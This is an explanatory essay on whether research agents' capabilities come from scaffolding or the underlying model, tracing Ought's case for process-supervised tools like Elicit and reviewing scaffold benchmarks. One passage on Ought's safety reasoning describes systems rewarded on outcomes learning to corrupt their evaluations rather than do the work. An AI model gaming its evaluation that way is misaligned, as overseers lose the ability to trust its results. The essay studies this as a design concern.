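# Scaffolding or the underlying model: where the capability of AI research agents comes from, and whether product design can keep it differential

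## What the dispute is about

A research agent is software that uses a language model to carry out several steps of a research task, such as finding papers, reading them, running experiments and writing up the results. Examples include OpenAI's Deep Research and Elicit, a literature-review tool that began at the nonprofit Ought. Many of the organisations that build research agents rent the language model from a large AI developer and write only the software around it. Some of them hope their software will speed up chosen kinds of research, such as medicine or AI safety, without speeding up AI development in general. Critics doubt that product design can achieve this, because they think improvements in the tools come almost entirely from improvements in the models.

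### One question through a research agent

A physician might want to know whether iron supplements reduce fatigue in women who have low iron stores but no anaemia. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* laid out a procedure for a similar question about iron in April 2022. An agent today might follow it roughly like this.

The physician types the question. The program around the model passes it on with an instruction to propose search terms, and the model returns a handful. The program runs those searches in a database of medical papers and gets back, say, three hundred abstracts. Before reading any of them, the model drafts inclusion criteria, the rules that decide which studies count. The program stops and shows the draft to the physician, who rules out studies of pregnant women and approves the rest. The program then sends the model each abstract in a separate request, with the same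 four questions: whether the study addresses this question or a closely related one, whether its participants resemble these patients, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is tolerable. A study that fails on any point is dropped. The model receives the remaining studies and writes a summary answer. If none remain, the program loosens the question and searches again.

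The *underlying model* in this story is the trained language model. Its *weights* are the numbers, usually many billions, learned in training that determine how it turns input text into output text. The *scaffold*, also called a harness or a wrapper, is the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a control loop. *Retrieval* means finding documents outside the model and placing them in its input. A *human checkpoint* is a point where a person must review, correct or approve something before the system continues, as the physician did with the criteria. The loop distinguishes this kind of system from an ordinary chat window. *A name for the things that AI companies are building* makes the loop part of the definition, in which the scaffold repeatedly turns the model's responses into new prompts by itself.

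The agent design survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair $\langle \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{H} \rangle$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model (or models, if the product switches between them) and $\mathcal{H}$ is the scaffold. It divides the scaffold into six parts, and the iron review uses all six.

| Part of the scaffold | Its work in the iron review |
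|---|---|
| Observation interface | Converts database replies and paper files into text that the model can take in |
| Context manager | Selects the abstract, criteria and instructions that go into each request |
| Control loop | Orders the steps, repeats failed requests, returns to the search when no study survives |
| Action interface | Turns the model's proposed search terms into real database queries |
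| State and artifact store | Keeps the list of accepted and rejected studies, with the reasons |
| Verification and governance | Holds the run until the physician approves the criteria; checks the answer against the papers |

The table has no separate row for retrieval because retrieval involves several of the listed components. A query goes out through the action interface, passages come back through the observation interface, and the context manager selects which ones the model gets.

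In the same survey, Guo and colleagues write the probability of an output $Y$ as $P_\theta(Y \mid C)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $C$ is the context, meaning everything in the model's input at that moment. Better prompts, better retrieval and the physician's corrections all change $C$, but only training changes $\theta$. A builder who leaves $\theta$ alone works with a *fixed model*, which is what people usually mean when they say that they "only add scaffolding".

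Training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. *Post-training* covers what follows, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, capability improvements come increasingly from post-training.

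This makes the phrase "base model" easy to misread, so "underlying model" is clearer. In machine learning, "base model" often refers to a model that has only been pretrained. In arguments about research tools, it usually refers to the finished model inside the product, including post-training, and Guo and colleagues use it that way when they describe experiments "under a fixed base model". Someone who hears the narrower meaning in "the tool is only as good as its base model" will take it for a claim about pretraining, when the speaker meant everything the developer did to the weights.

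### Why anyone wants a differential tool

General capabilities are abilities useful across most tasks, including building better AI. A tool is *differential* if it advances its chosen uses more than it advances general capabilities. The standard is relative, so an agent for medical reviews could speed up AI research slightly and still qualify if it sped up medical reviews much more. Whether that benefit justifies speeding up AI research is a separate question that depends on how dangerous one thinks faster AI progress is.

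Most people who want such tools worry about the order in which capabilities arrive. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that speeding up a protective application even slightly could matter if it puts the protection in place before the danger arrives. The paper's list of applications includes forecasting, automated negotiation, screening for pandemic pathogens and automated research into AI safety. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith calls for the "differential use of frontier AI labor" to make new systems safer, track their risks and hold back development where necessary.

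Some also suspect that models, by default, help more with the kind of work that builds AI, such as programming, than with safety research. *LLMs for Alignment Research*, an essay about an earlier generation of models, reports that they were a real help with programming, since a user could keep pointing out faults until the code worked, but produced "garbage" on technical AI safety. If those who suspect this are right, a tool that only evened out the difference would be an improvement.

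Everyone in this discussion can accept that a differential tool has downsides. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) treats any hastening of AI as a loss to weigh against the benefit of having the application sooner. It compares a world that has the tool with one that goes without it, gets advanced AI somewhat later and is perhaps better prepared for it.

### Attribution, spillover and design

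The dispute combines three questions. One is attribution, or how much of the agent's performance comes from the scaffold and how much from the model. Engineers argue about this for reasons unrelated to safety. *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026), published in the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space, likens it to an old puzzle from finance. If a trader makes three million dollars, how much did she earn by skill, and how much would any competent person have made in the same job? Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, says of the product that "all the secret sauce, it's all in the model". Jerry Liu, whose company LlamaIndex sells software for connecting models to documents, says that "The Model Harness is Everything". Latent Space notes that each camp has a commercial interest in the part of the agent it credits.

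Experiments can measure what a given scaffold adds to a given model, and the reported effects range from nearly nothing to very large. But when both the scaffold and the model improve, there is no single way to divide the credit between them. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, points out that an agent with 95 per cent reliability at each step will finish a 20-step task only about 36 per cent of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$), assuming that errors are independent and every step must succeed. If the builder adds a check that catches and repairs half of all errors, reliability per step rises to 97.5 per cent and the success rate to about 60 per cent. A new model that makes half as many errors would achieve the same without the check. With both, the success rate is about 78 per cent. The check therefore adds about 24 percentage points on the old model but fewer than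 18 on the new one, so the scaffold's share of the total rise depends on which change is counted first.

*Spillover* is the part of a tool's effect that reaches general capabilities or AI research. The question is whether improving the tool speeds up AI in general. An agent that screens iron trials could screen papers on how to train language models if it were given a different database. Forethought distinguishes between applications. Automated negotiation looks peripheral to AI progress, and could affect its speed only by attracting investment to AI or drawing talented people away from other AI work. Automated research is a harder case, since methods that automate one field may help automate another.

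The remaining question is whether the builder's *design* choices can change how much the agent advances its chosen use relative to everything else. The builder of the iron agent decides whether its database holds only clinical trials or computer science as well, who may have an account, and whether the screening questions suit only medicine. These decisions may matter a great deal, or users may find ways around them.

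Knowing whether a capability comes from the scaffold or the model does not settle whether it will spill over into other uses. McAteer reports that OpenAI raised the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent by changing only the scaffold. One change kept the model's earlier reasoning available to it at later steps. The other was compaction, which condenses the record of a long run so that it fits into the model's input. The gain came from the scaffold, since the weights did not change, but it need not stay inside one product. Retained reasoning and compaction ought to help with almost any long task, including the many in AI research, so a large scaffold effect can itself be a gain in general capabilities.

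The source of a tool's capability also does not settle whether design can keep it differential, because a tool can get all of its capability from the underlying model and still serve one purpose. For example, a small firm might sell a product consisting of one prompt and a connection to a registry of clinical trials to the committees that write treatment guidelines. Practically all of the product's performance would come from the rented model, and it would improve as soon as the developer released a better one. Yet the committees would use it only to review treatments. The model would have existed without the firm, but this use of it might not have, or might have come later.

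### The two positions

Builders argue that large developers will train their next models whether or not anyone makes a better tool for literature reviews, and that a builder who works with a fixed model does not change its weights. The builder can still influence where and when the model's existing ability is used. *Elicit*, a post by the tool's makers about their plans for it, describes the goal as channelling the growth of AI "toward good reasoning". Markets will do some of this anyway. Forethought concedes that work on the most obviously profitable applications may speed them up by only weeks or months, but expects that neglected ones could arrive many months or even years sooner if someone worked on them. It lists scaffolds, evaluations, interfaces and the trust of institutions among the means. A scaffold that the next model makes obsolete can still have been worth building if it helped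 during a critical period. Builders can also argue that some of what they supply is not raw ability. The physician can look up which studies were excluded and why, and a more capable model does not provide that record unless someone designs a product to keep it.

The critics attribute the quality of the answer to the model, which reads a trial closely, notices sources of bias and weighs conflicting results. These skills are as useful for AI research as for medicine. The critics also think the builder's contribution shrinks with every model release. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Latent Space, recalls that engineers once built elaborate systems that called older models repeatedly to get something like reasoning out of them. He says that later models, trained to reason, didn't need these systems and often did worse with them. McAteer describes this as a cycle in which developers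 train a model inside a scaffold, the model learns to do what the scaffold did, and engineers delete the leftover code. Every successful product also gives people another reason to pay for frontier models and invest in them.

Builders face a dilemma. If the scaffold adds little to the underlying model, the tool's effects on the world are the model's effects. If it adds a lot, it probably does so by making the model better at long and difficult work of every kind, which is capabilities research. Builders reply that a scaffold might instead add a lot in one field and almost nothing outside it, as a carefully built set of criteria for judging clinical trials would.

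## The argument for building research tools from supervised steps

In 2022 Ought, which had about ten people, published the fullest case that design can make a research tool differential, in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a companion post about its product Elicit, and exchanges with readers. The case is broader than the claim that a builder "only adds scaffolding", because Ought also changed model weights. In the *Elicit* post, it counted itself among the first users of fine-tuning for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It trained the model to answer a researcher's question in one sentence based on an abstract. Ought expected Elicit to be differential because of how people would divide the work and judge the parts.

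### Judging steps or judging results

Ought placed machine learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Designers of an outcome-based system tune all its parts together to improve a score for the final result. In a process-based system, people split the task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly.

MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi without human games, is Ought's example of the outcome end. One of its networks turns the board into an internal state, another predicts how a move changes that state, and a third suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Training adjusts all three jointly for reward, so the internal state only has to be useful to the other networks. It need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, even though the second network looks like a model of the world. Ought's example of the process end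 is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers couldn't launch it a thousand times and keep the design that worked best, so they relied on their understanding of the modules and of the plan for unfolding them.

A developer could train one network to go straight from questions to answers, or train separate networks to write search queries, pick out extracts and condense them, each using human examples or feedback. Most systems fall somewhere between these. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that browsed the web, had recognisable steps, but it learned which queries to write through ratings of its final answers.

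This spectrum does not match the division between model and scaffold. A builder with a fixed model can write each prompt so that its step makes sense by itself, or can optimise for outcomes without changing the model's weights, by trying thousands of combinations of prompts and keeping whichever scores best at the end. Ought also granted that a neural network is always somewhat outcome-based internally, since training sets the weights in each layer to whatever makes the whole network perform well. Supervising the process of a tool like Elicit therefore means supervising what passes between calls to the model.

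### Tasks that nobody can score

Training AI on outcomes requires collecting many of them. A video service can measure within minutes whether a recommendation kept someone watching, and it can collect millions of such results a day. A health ministry that wants to know the effects of a vaccine over thirty years would have to wait thirty years for one result. Ought argued that collecting outcomes is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" for long-range forecasting, policy, institutional planning and AI alignment research. It considered outcomes easier to collect for holding people's attention, persuading them in short conversations and developing physical technologies such as new toxic molecules. If developers rely on outcomes, AI will improve sooner at these tasks, some of which make good policy more urgent.

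Decomposition is supposed to correct this. Nobody can check a thirty-year forecast today, but people can check whether a particular trial supports one of its claims. If a long task can be broken into short ones that people can judge now, those judgments provide the feedback that the whole task lacks. This idea is called *factored cognition*. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Ought, defined it as the research question of whether, and how, complex thinking can be broken down into small pieces that are meaningful by themselves. A model can also choose how to divide the task, so the designer doesn't need to foresee every question.

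The argument is weakest in its assumption that good steps add up to a good answer. Every step in a forecast might be sound while the forecast omits a consideration that no step covers. Ought made its claim conditional on people being able to reliably reduce long tasks to short ones. A reader objected that people do not know the right process for many of these tasks, and that a fixed process might limit what a model can find. Another doubted that a large modular system is easier to understand. He thought he could predict the failures of a system optimised for one known outcome better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of code.

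Ought also had a safety reason for preferring to supervise process. A system rewarded for high evaluations may eventually get them more easily by corrupting the evaluation than by doing the work. People who understand the role of each component have a better chance of preventing this. Ought thought the usefulness argument would matter first and the safety argument later. It expected the two to become the same argument once AI made most decisions, because an AI that only pursued measurable proxies would be either unusable for the tasks people care about or dangerous if they used it anyway.

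### From a study to a paragraph

In an August 2022 question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ought gave an example of these small tasks. Readers of clinical trials often ask, "Was this a double-blind study?" Ought split that question into whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were. It split the part about participants again, into whether there was a placebo and whether participants knew if they were in the placebo group. To find out whether there was a placebo, the system finds the paragraphs that relate to placebos, then asks the model whether each one states that there was a placebo. The model returns a degree of confidence and the phrases that support its answer.

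The methods section of a trial of iron tablets might include this sentence: "Women in the control group received capsules of identical appearance containing starch." The model labels the paragraph as describing a placebo and marks the words about starch capsules. The system must then determine whether the women could tell which capsules they had, and then whether the staff who measured their fatigue knew. It can call the study double-blind only when every question has an answer. If the result is wrong, a person can follow the tree of questions down to the paragraph where the error began. Stuhlmüller described software that Ought built for this purpose, which recorded the input and output of every step.

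The method can produce errors because each step lacks the context of the whole paper. Stuhlmüller wrote that the steps deliberately "don't share the larger context", so that each is responsible for its own conclusion. Suppose the discussion section of the iron trial mentions a placebo used by a different research group ten years earlier. A model given only that paragraph could wrongly conclude that the iron trial used a placebo, while a model given the entire paper would attribute the placebo to the other study. The builder can add a step to check which study used the placebo, but only after noticing the problem.

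### Why each design attracts more investment

Ought believed that early choices between process and outcomes would be hard to reverse, and called both designs attractors. The outcome design has the stronger pull. Ought conceded that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any single metric. The reason is simple. Let $\phi$ stand for all the adjustable settings of a system, $L(\phi)$ for its error on the chosen metric, and $\phi_p$ for the settings that a team reached by supervising each step. Joint tuning can search every setting, including $\phi_p$, so the best it can find is at least as good:

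$$\min_{\phi} L(\phi) \le L(\phi_p)$$

In practice the search may miss the best settings, or find settings that do well on the test cases and badly elsewhere. The inequality also doesn't apply to tasks where no one can measure $L$, which are the tasks Ought cared about most. Where a metric exists, though, a company that starts with sensible steps will be tempted to tune them together for the final score. The steps then lose their separate meanings, so nobody can still check them one at a time.

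Ought's account of the opposite pull was more speculative. It imagined an advanced process-based system in which one part proposes changes and another reviews them. The reviewer would reject a change that raised the overall score but left a component without a clear role. A reader asked why anyone maintaining a commercial system would include such a rule, given the strong pressure to improve the final metric. Ought acknowledged that the mechanism protected only individual systems and assumed a fairly sharp line between components with and without a clear role.

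The same reader offered cost as a better reason for modular systems to survive. Someone building a robot arm could train a network to turn camera images directly into movements, or could join a general vision network to a general movement network and share the cost of training both with many other users. Language technology already worked this way, he noted, since nobody outside the largest companies trained models from scratch. His argument explains well why a small company builds a modular product, but it is less reassuring about safety, because the shared module may be a large model trained on outcomes.

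In 2022 Ought thought that either supervising steps or training on outcomes could still become the main way to build AI systems. Most deployed software still consisted of understandable parts with a little machine learning inside. But computer vision and language processing had also begun with structured systems, and end-to-end training had far outperformed them. DeepMind and OpenAI also had better infrastructure for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps. Ought wanted people to know how to supervise steps by the time early trouble with advanced AI made them look for an alternative, and this didn't require the approach to prevail everywhere.

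### The objections of 2022

A participant in the August session thought Ought's aim sounded like general problem-solving. He said someone could use high-quality reasoning to plan military robots, which made it more worrying than a chess program. Ought replied that every tool can be used for something outside its purpose, but is unlikely to do it as well as a tool made for it. That is a fair description of the Elicit of 2022, which worked best on questions about the effect of one thing on another in empirical studies, but it fits the plans for Elicit much less well. The last stage of the roadmap in *Elicit*, from 2025 onwards, was a tool for "any task involving evidence, arguments, plans and decisions", and planning military robots would fall within that purpose.

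Ought also answered that it could monitor and restrict use. It considered misuse easier to handle than misalignment, because misuse resembles problems that people already face, and suggested that Elicit itself could help judge whether a particular use was acceptable. Monitoring works if bad uses look different from good ones, as a request for help with a nerve agent does. But the same search for papers on training language models more efficiently might come from a safety researcher with a small budget or from an engineer at a frontier laboratory.

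The question of whether Elicit would speed up capabilities research more than safety research came up in April 2022, under the post *Ought's theory of change*. Ought expected Elicit to contribute something to capabilities but to reduce existential risk overall, by producing more and better thinking about how to reduce it and by moving machine learning towards designs that are easier to align. Ought argued that the worry about capabilities presupposes that Elicit is extremely useful, in which case it should be extremely useful for safety as well. It therefore expected both benefits to grow with Elicit's contribution to capabilities.

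That argument links the effects but does not show that the good ones are bigger. Suppose a tool makes every AI researcher 5 per cent faster, and there are twenty capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. For each extra capabilities researcher's worth of work, the tool adds one twentieth of a safety researcher's. It speeds up both fields in the same proportion, so it is not differential between them. Someone could still welcome the tool, but only if they thought a unit of safety work did at least twenty times as much good as a unit of capabilities work did harm. Effect (b) would help more, but it depends on large developers copying Elicit's design.

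The stronger part of the reply was Ought's plan to shift the balance by concentrating on safety research, especially conceptual work, and by favouring more altruistic collaborators and users. Ought admitted that it was "not doing this very well today". It said that, with this focus, Elicit would be unlikely to advance capabilities much compared with tools and organisations that openly pursued them. It promised to study Elicit's effects and change its plans if the harms outweighed the benefits.

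A user's comment on *Elicit* that month suggests that Ought still had far to go. He reported that the tool did not seem to cover LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where much alignment research appears. He found it far more useful for general machine learning and capabilities topics, and had mostly stopped trying it for alignment after several searches found nothing. This is one person's experience. He suspected the cause was the collection of papers Elicit searched. It was a standard academic collection, which favoured capabilities research however carefully Ought supervised the steps.

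Ought acknowledged that its tools depended on the underlying models. In the August session a team member wrote that models were barely good enough to stand in for crowd workers, and that the best solution to some product problems could "just be to scale up the models". For example, when GPT-3 wrote one-sentence answers, it was given the whole abstract and could have copied out the most relevant sentence, yet it sometimes invented findings. Fine-tuning made the answers clearer but at first made the inventions worse. Better training data then brought misrepresentations down to about 10 per cent, which Ought called unacceptable. Ought was confident that model capacity would grow, and most critics of differential tools would agree. It saw its own job as supplying the data and training objectives to make good use of whatever capacity existed.

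### Elicit after Ought

In September 2023 the board of the nonprofit Ought announced that it had turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Ought, 2023). Ought sold its intellectual property to the company, moved most of its staff there, kept an equity stake and expected to do very little itself for some years. Its board included Paul Christiano, whose arguments for building agents from decomposed steps had inspired much of Ought's work. The board believed that Elicit, which had raised $9 million, could pursue the same mission better with investors' money. A year earlier, an Ought team member had guessed that choosing well between research and product would be harder in a for-profit. Ought had also pointed out, in answering the question about capabilities, that a nonprofit had no obligation to succeed commercially.

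The new company, Elicit, kept the old principles. In an October 2023 safety statement, it said it favoured transparent systems made of "bounded components over large black-box models" and predicted that process-based systems would come to dominate.

By late 2025, large general models were doing the most important steps in Elicit. Two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, Elicit's *Evaluating Claude Opus 4.5* compared it with other models on the company's own tasks. Opus 4.5 was accurate 96.5 per cent of the time when answering questions about papers and extracting data from them, against 89.4 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so the choice of model alone changed the error rate by a factor of three. In written reports, 62 per cent of Opus's claims had good support, against 54 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Elicit's previous best model for the job. These were a company's quick internal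 tests, and staff who read five pairs of reports closely found that the two Claude models reached the same conclusions. Still, the episode is what critics of scaffolding would predict, since within three days of the release Elicit was telling customers that the new model had improved extraction and reduced hallucinations.

It also weakens the safety side of the 2022 argument. Ought wanted to use smaller models for individual parts of a task, to limit computation that nobody could inspect. A frontier model doing one step of a literature review may reason at length before it answers, and Elicit can supervise only the question and the reply.

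Elicit still breaks research into defined steps, but it now lets the model choose more of them. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, the introduction to a podcast interview with Elicit's founders, the company responded to reasoning models by defining a small programming language of basic reasoning operations. A frontier model assembles these into a workflow for each question, and the software guarantees that each operation runs as defined. Ought had predicted in 2022 that models would take over dividing up tasks. By September 2026, Elicit (2026) was turning its separate tools for finding papers and extracting data into skills inside a single Research Agent.

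Elicit's May 2026 release for systematic reviews, which are literature reviews that follow a published protocol, contains the clearest statement of what the steps contribute. Elicit attributed the accuracy to new screening and extraction models, without naming the underlying models. On abstracts, the screening models kept 97 per cent of the relevant papers and rejected 93 per cent of the irrelevant ones. Elicit credited its step-by-step process with making searches repeatable, documenting a reason for every exclusion and linking every extracted value to its source. It argued that general chatbots, however good their models are, are unusable for such reviews because they lack this process.

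Decomposition also allows people to test each stage separately. Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues compared Elicit with published Cochrane reviews, a respected series of medical reviews, in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*. Elicit's search found an average of 95.0 per cent of the included studies across 888 reviews. When it screened full texts, it kept 99.5 per cent of the papers that belonged but rejected only 70.1 per cent of those that did not. These separate results show a reviewer which stage to check. Half of the study's authors work for Elicit and half for Pfizer. An outside test, *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer*, found that Elicit extracted data with 81.4 per cent accuracy, against 86.7 per cent for human reviewers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

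None of these tests isolates the effect of the process on accuracy. The closest is a 2024 study by Australia's national science agency, which Elicit cites in its evaluation. In it, Elicit gave better answers about fisheries papers than GPT-4-Turbo, whether the researchers called that model once or several times. But Elicit does not specify in its summary which model its product was using, so the advantage could have come from the model, the scaffold or both.

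### How the premises fared

The premise about unmeasurable tasks has held up best. Elicit observed in *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from an investor update, that models were progressing much faster on easily verified tasks, such as finding a security flaw and confirming that it works. Even Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which hallucinated less than earlier models, remained weak at calibration, at separating correlation from cause and at judging which strategies would work where it could not easily check. Elicit sells a remedy for this weakness, so it benefits if the weakness lasts. But Ought had described the same pattern four years earlier and given the same reason for it.

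Whether decomposition closes the gap is much less certain. Elicit says it now works on turning hard-to-verify tasks into easy-to-verify ones through decomposition, process supervision, and checks on sources and consistency. Its best evidence so far comes from a test it wrote itself, *BioDecisionBench*, which has 40 tasks based on 26 cases of failed reasoning in the life sciences. Elicit reports that its Research Agent set a new performance frontier on this test.

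Ought was right that developers would be strongly drawn to outcome-based training, but too hopeful about the process-based alternative. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Elicit's *Against RL* conceded that reinforcement learning "might finally be starting to actually work" for language models and had many successes ahead. It still called the method "at worst an incredibly unsafe dead end", and proposed instead that a system could learn as a whole while the models inside it stay unchanged. Stuhlmüller had conceded earlier, in notes on a talk about factored cognition, that "ultimately you probably need RL to be competitive". The large developers had not moved to the design that effect (b) required, and Elicit was paying to use their models. The process-based design survived because customers in regulated industries need records that they can audit. Ought had mentioned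 transparency laws as one force that might help.

The plan to favour safety research did not last in its original form. By April 2026 Elicit's main business was health economics, the work of estimating whether a drug is worth its price, and it had agreements with about six of the twenty largest pharmaceutical companies. It said that it could not start with problems that lacked revenue potential, and that organisations prefer to buy things with "clean measurable payoffs". Buyers thus have the same bias towards measurable results that Ought had hoped to counteract in training. Elicit acknowledged that health economics is not the most central field for managing the arrival of advanced AI. Companies use the work to convince authorities to pay for their drugs, and Elicit acknowledged that it is "significantly about persuasion", which Ought had listed in 2022 among the uses it wanted AI to serve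 less.

Still, drug pricing is far removed from training language models, so the Elicit of 2026 may well be more differential than the Elicit of 2022. If so, the change came from its customers and the evidence they need, because the tool already decomposed tasks when the user looking for alignment papers gave up on it. Nobody has measured how differential it is. Elicit reported in 2023 that more than 200,000 researchers used it each month and named OpenAI among their employers, but that count does not show how many were looking for ways to build better models. The product is also becoming more general. In June 2026, Elicit's *A more powerful Research Agent, with updated usage limits* announced that the agent could analyze data, draw plots and work with uploaded files, from gene sequences to microscope images.

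## What a scaffold and retrieval add when the model does not change

Elicit's published tests could not separate what its step-by-step process adds from what its rented models add. An experimenter can separate the two by keeping one model's weights fixed, changing the software around it and scoring each version on the same tasks. The reported effects range from a loss of several points to a score nearly three times as high. Scaffolds help through a few mechanisms, each of which can also fail.

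### Retrieval

In retrieval, the model first turns a question into search queries. For each query, a search engine ranks the documents in its collection by shared words or similarity of meaning. The program then adds passages from the top-ranked documents to the model's context.

Retrieval helps most when the exact content of a document matters. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google research agent for mathematicians that runs on standard Gemini models. On one problem in representation theory, the agent looked up the precise statements of the relevant theorems and applied them. Gemini models without access to the literature tried more general theorems and could not match their conditions to the problem.

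Retrieval fails if the query uses the wrong words or if the collection lacks the right document, as happened to the Elicit user looking for alignment papers. Even when the search succeeds, passages on a side issue can pull the answer towards that issue, and a model that would have written a balanced report from memory may write a narrow one from the five pages it received.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured something like this in *ScaffoldAgent*, using long reports that agents wrote from web searches. Their scaffold keeps an outline of the report, with the evidence for each section attached. In each round it picks a section that needs work, then splits it, merges it with a similar one or looks for better evidence. It scores every change by how relevant and new the evidence is, how coherent the outline is and how good a trial draft is. All the results below come from the same model,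 DeepSeek-V3.2, on the DeepResearch Bench benchmark.

| Set-up | Report quality | Citation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone, without search | 43.68 | no citations |
| Simple retrieval | 39.50 | 16.18 |
| ScaffoldAgent, outline can only grow | 41.73 | 59.32 |
| ScaffoldAgent without the trial-draft score | 43.58 | 50.82 |
| ScaffoldAgent without the evidence score | 45.42 | 55.68 |
| Complete ScaffoldAgent | 48.27 | 62.20 |

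Compared with the plain prompt, simple retrieval lowered report scores by about four points, and the complete scaffold raised them by nearly five. Without the trial drafts, the scaffold only matched the plain prompt. Searching therefore helped only when another part of the scaffold checked whether the results improved the report. The ranking was the same with a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, where simple retrieval scored 36.68, the plain prompt 39.54 and ScaffoldAgent 44.70. An elaborate scaffold is not always better than none. STORM, an earlier system that plans an outline before writing, scored 35.26 with DeepSeek-V3.2.

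A second benchmark, DeepResearch Gym, shows more clearly what the scaffold contributed. With Qwen3-32B, the average score across six qualities rose from 58.42 for the plain prompt to 75.83 for ScaffoldAgent. One of the six is support from sources, on which a report without citations gets zero. ScaffoldAgent scored 79.80 for support, which accounts for about three quarters of the rise. The average of the other five qualities rose by only five points, and clarity fell from 70.40 to 63.30. Most of what this scaffold added was therefore sourcing, which is what builders of research tools say they supply. But these agents searched the open web. Retrieval from scientific papers might do better, since the papers are more reliable and models are less likely to remember their details.

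### Decomposition and delegation

Ought's designers decided in advance how to split a question such as whether a trial was double-blind. Many newer scaffolds leave the split to the model. The model writes a brief for part of the task, and the program starts a second copy of the same model with only that brief in its context. The second copy, usually called a subagent, searches and reads until it can write a report, and only that report goes back to the main agent.

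Suppose someone asks for the name of a chemist who studied in Lyon, won a minor prize in the 1970s and later wrote about beekeeping. The main agent could send one subagent to list the prize's winners and another to look for chemists who wrote about bees. Each subagent may read forty pages, but the main agent receives only two short lists, which it compares.

The arrangement fails when the brief is poor. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *SearchSwarm* that a subagent with a bare instruction tends to search aimlessly or investigate facts the main agent has already confirmed. The main agent sees none of the subagent's work, so it may also accept a false report. Their scaffold therefore requires each brief to explain why the subtask matters, what the main agent has established and which leads it has ruled out. Reports must cite a source for every important conclusion so that the main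 agent can open the page and check. The main agent still decides which hypothesis to pursue and when to stop.

To test this design, Lan and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web. The model scored 47.7 with an existing scaffold, 50.0 with the delegation tool added and only a technical description of its inputs, and 57.7 with the full scaffold and all its instructions. The first gain is fewer than five questions, which could be luck, but the total gain is twenty. Most of the total gain came from telling the model how to delegate. The model could already write a useful brief but seldom did so unprompted, and it called subagents much more often under the full instructions.

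The ten-point gain also depends on the original scaffold. In the same paper's main comparison, DeepSeek V3.2 scores 67.6 on the full BrowseComp, a result its developer obtained by managing context differently. The two figures are not directly comparable because the question sets differ, but delegation might have added less to a stronger scaffold.

The same scaffold had no effect on a smaller model. Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model that its developer trained for web research, never called the delegation tool, so Lan and colleagues listed its scores as unchanged, at about 43.4 on BrowseComp. It began to delegate only after they trained it on examples. A scaffold can offer and recommend an action, but its effect depends on whether the model takes that action.

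### Managing a long context

A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take in at once. In SearchSwarm, the main agent's window holds 128,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models process. A long search can exceed that, so the scaffold must shorten the record of the run. It can drop the oldest material, keep only the latest few search results, or have the model write a summary and continue from there. It can also save notes in files outside the context for the model to read when needed.

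All of these methods lose information before anyone knows what will matter. In the iron review, a summary might record that a trial was excluded because its dose was unclear, but omit the trial's registration number. If the agent finds a correction fifty steps later that gives the dose under that number, it can't match the correction to the trial. A mistake in a summary is also harder to catch than a mistake in a document, because the original is no longer in the context. Files preserve the original, but the agent's context must still show that the file exists and may be worth opening.

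Better context management nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Lan and colleagues regard delegation as another form of context management, because the brief to a subagent and the report it returns are both summaries written for a particular purpose. If they are right, a builder who already manages context well should expect less from adding subagents. When an approach to a problem fails, the AI co-mathematician keeps the attempt in its shared files, so later attempts can start from what went wrong.

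### Repeated attempts and selection

A program can also give the model the same problem many times and choose among the answers. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Repeated attempts help a model that succeeds occasionally much more than one that succeeds very rarely. A model that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in fifty. At a success rate of 0.05 per cent, that chance is about 2.5 per cent, and reaching 92 per cent would take more than five thousand attempts.

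The formula is too optimistic when applied to an average over problems of unequal difficulty. A model that always solves half of a test and never solves the other half has an average success rate of 50 per cent, but it will still solve only half after fifty attempts. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, provides some evidence of this pattern. Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of 48 very hard mathematics problems in one run, and that all the models it had ever tested, including this one, had solved 17 between them. Pooling the earlier models' many attempts with this run added only two problems, though those models were weaker.

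Having a right answer somewhere in the pile is no use unless something can recognise it. Suppose a checker accepts a right answer with probability $s$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, and the program returns the first answer that the checker accepts. The chance that this answer is right is

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

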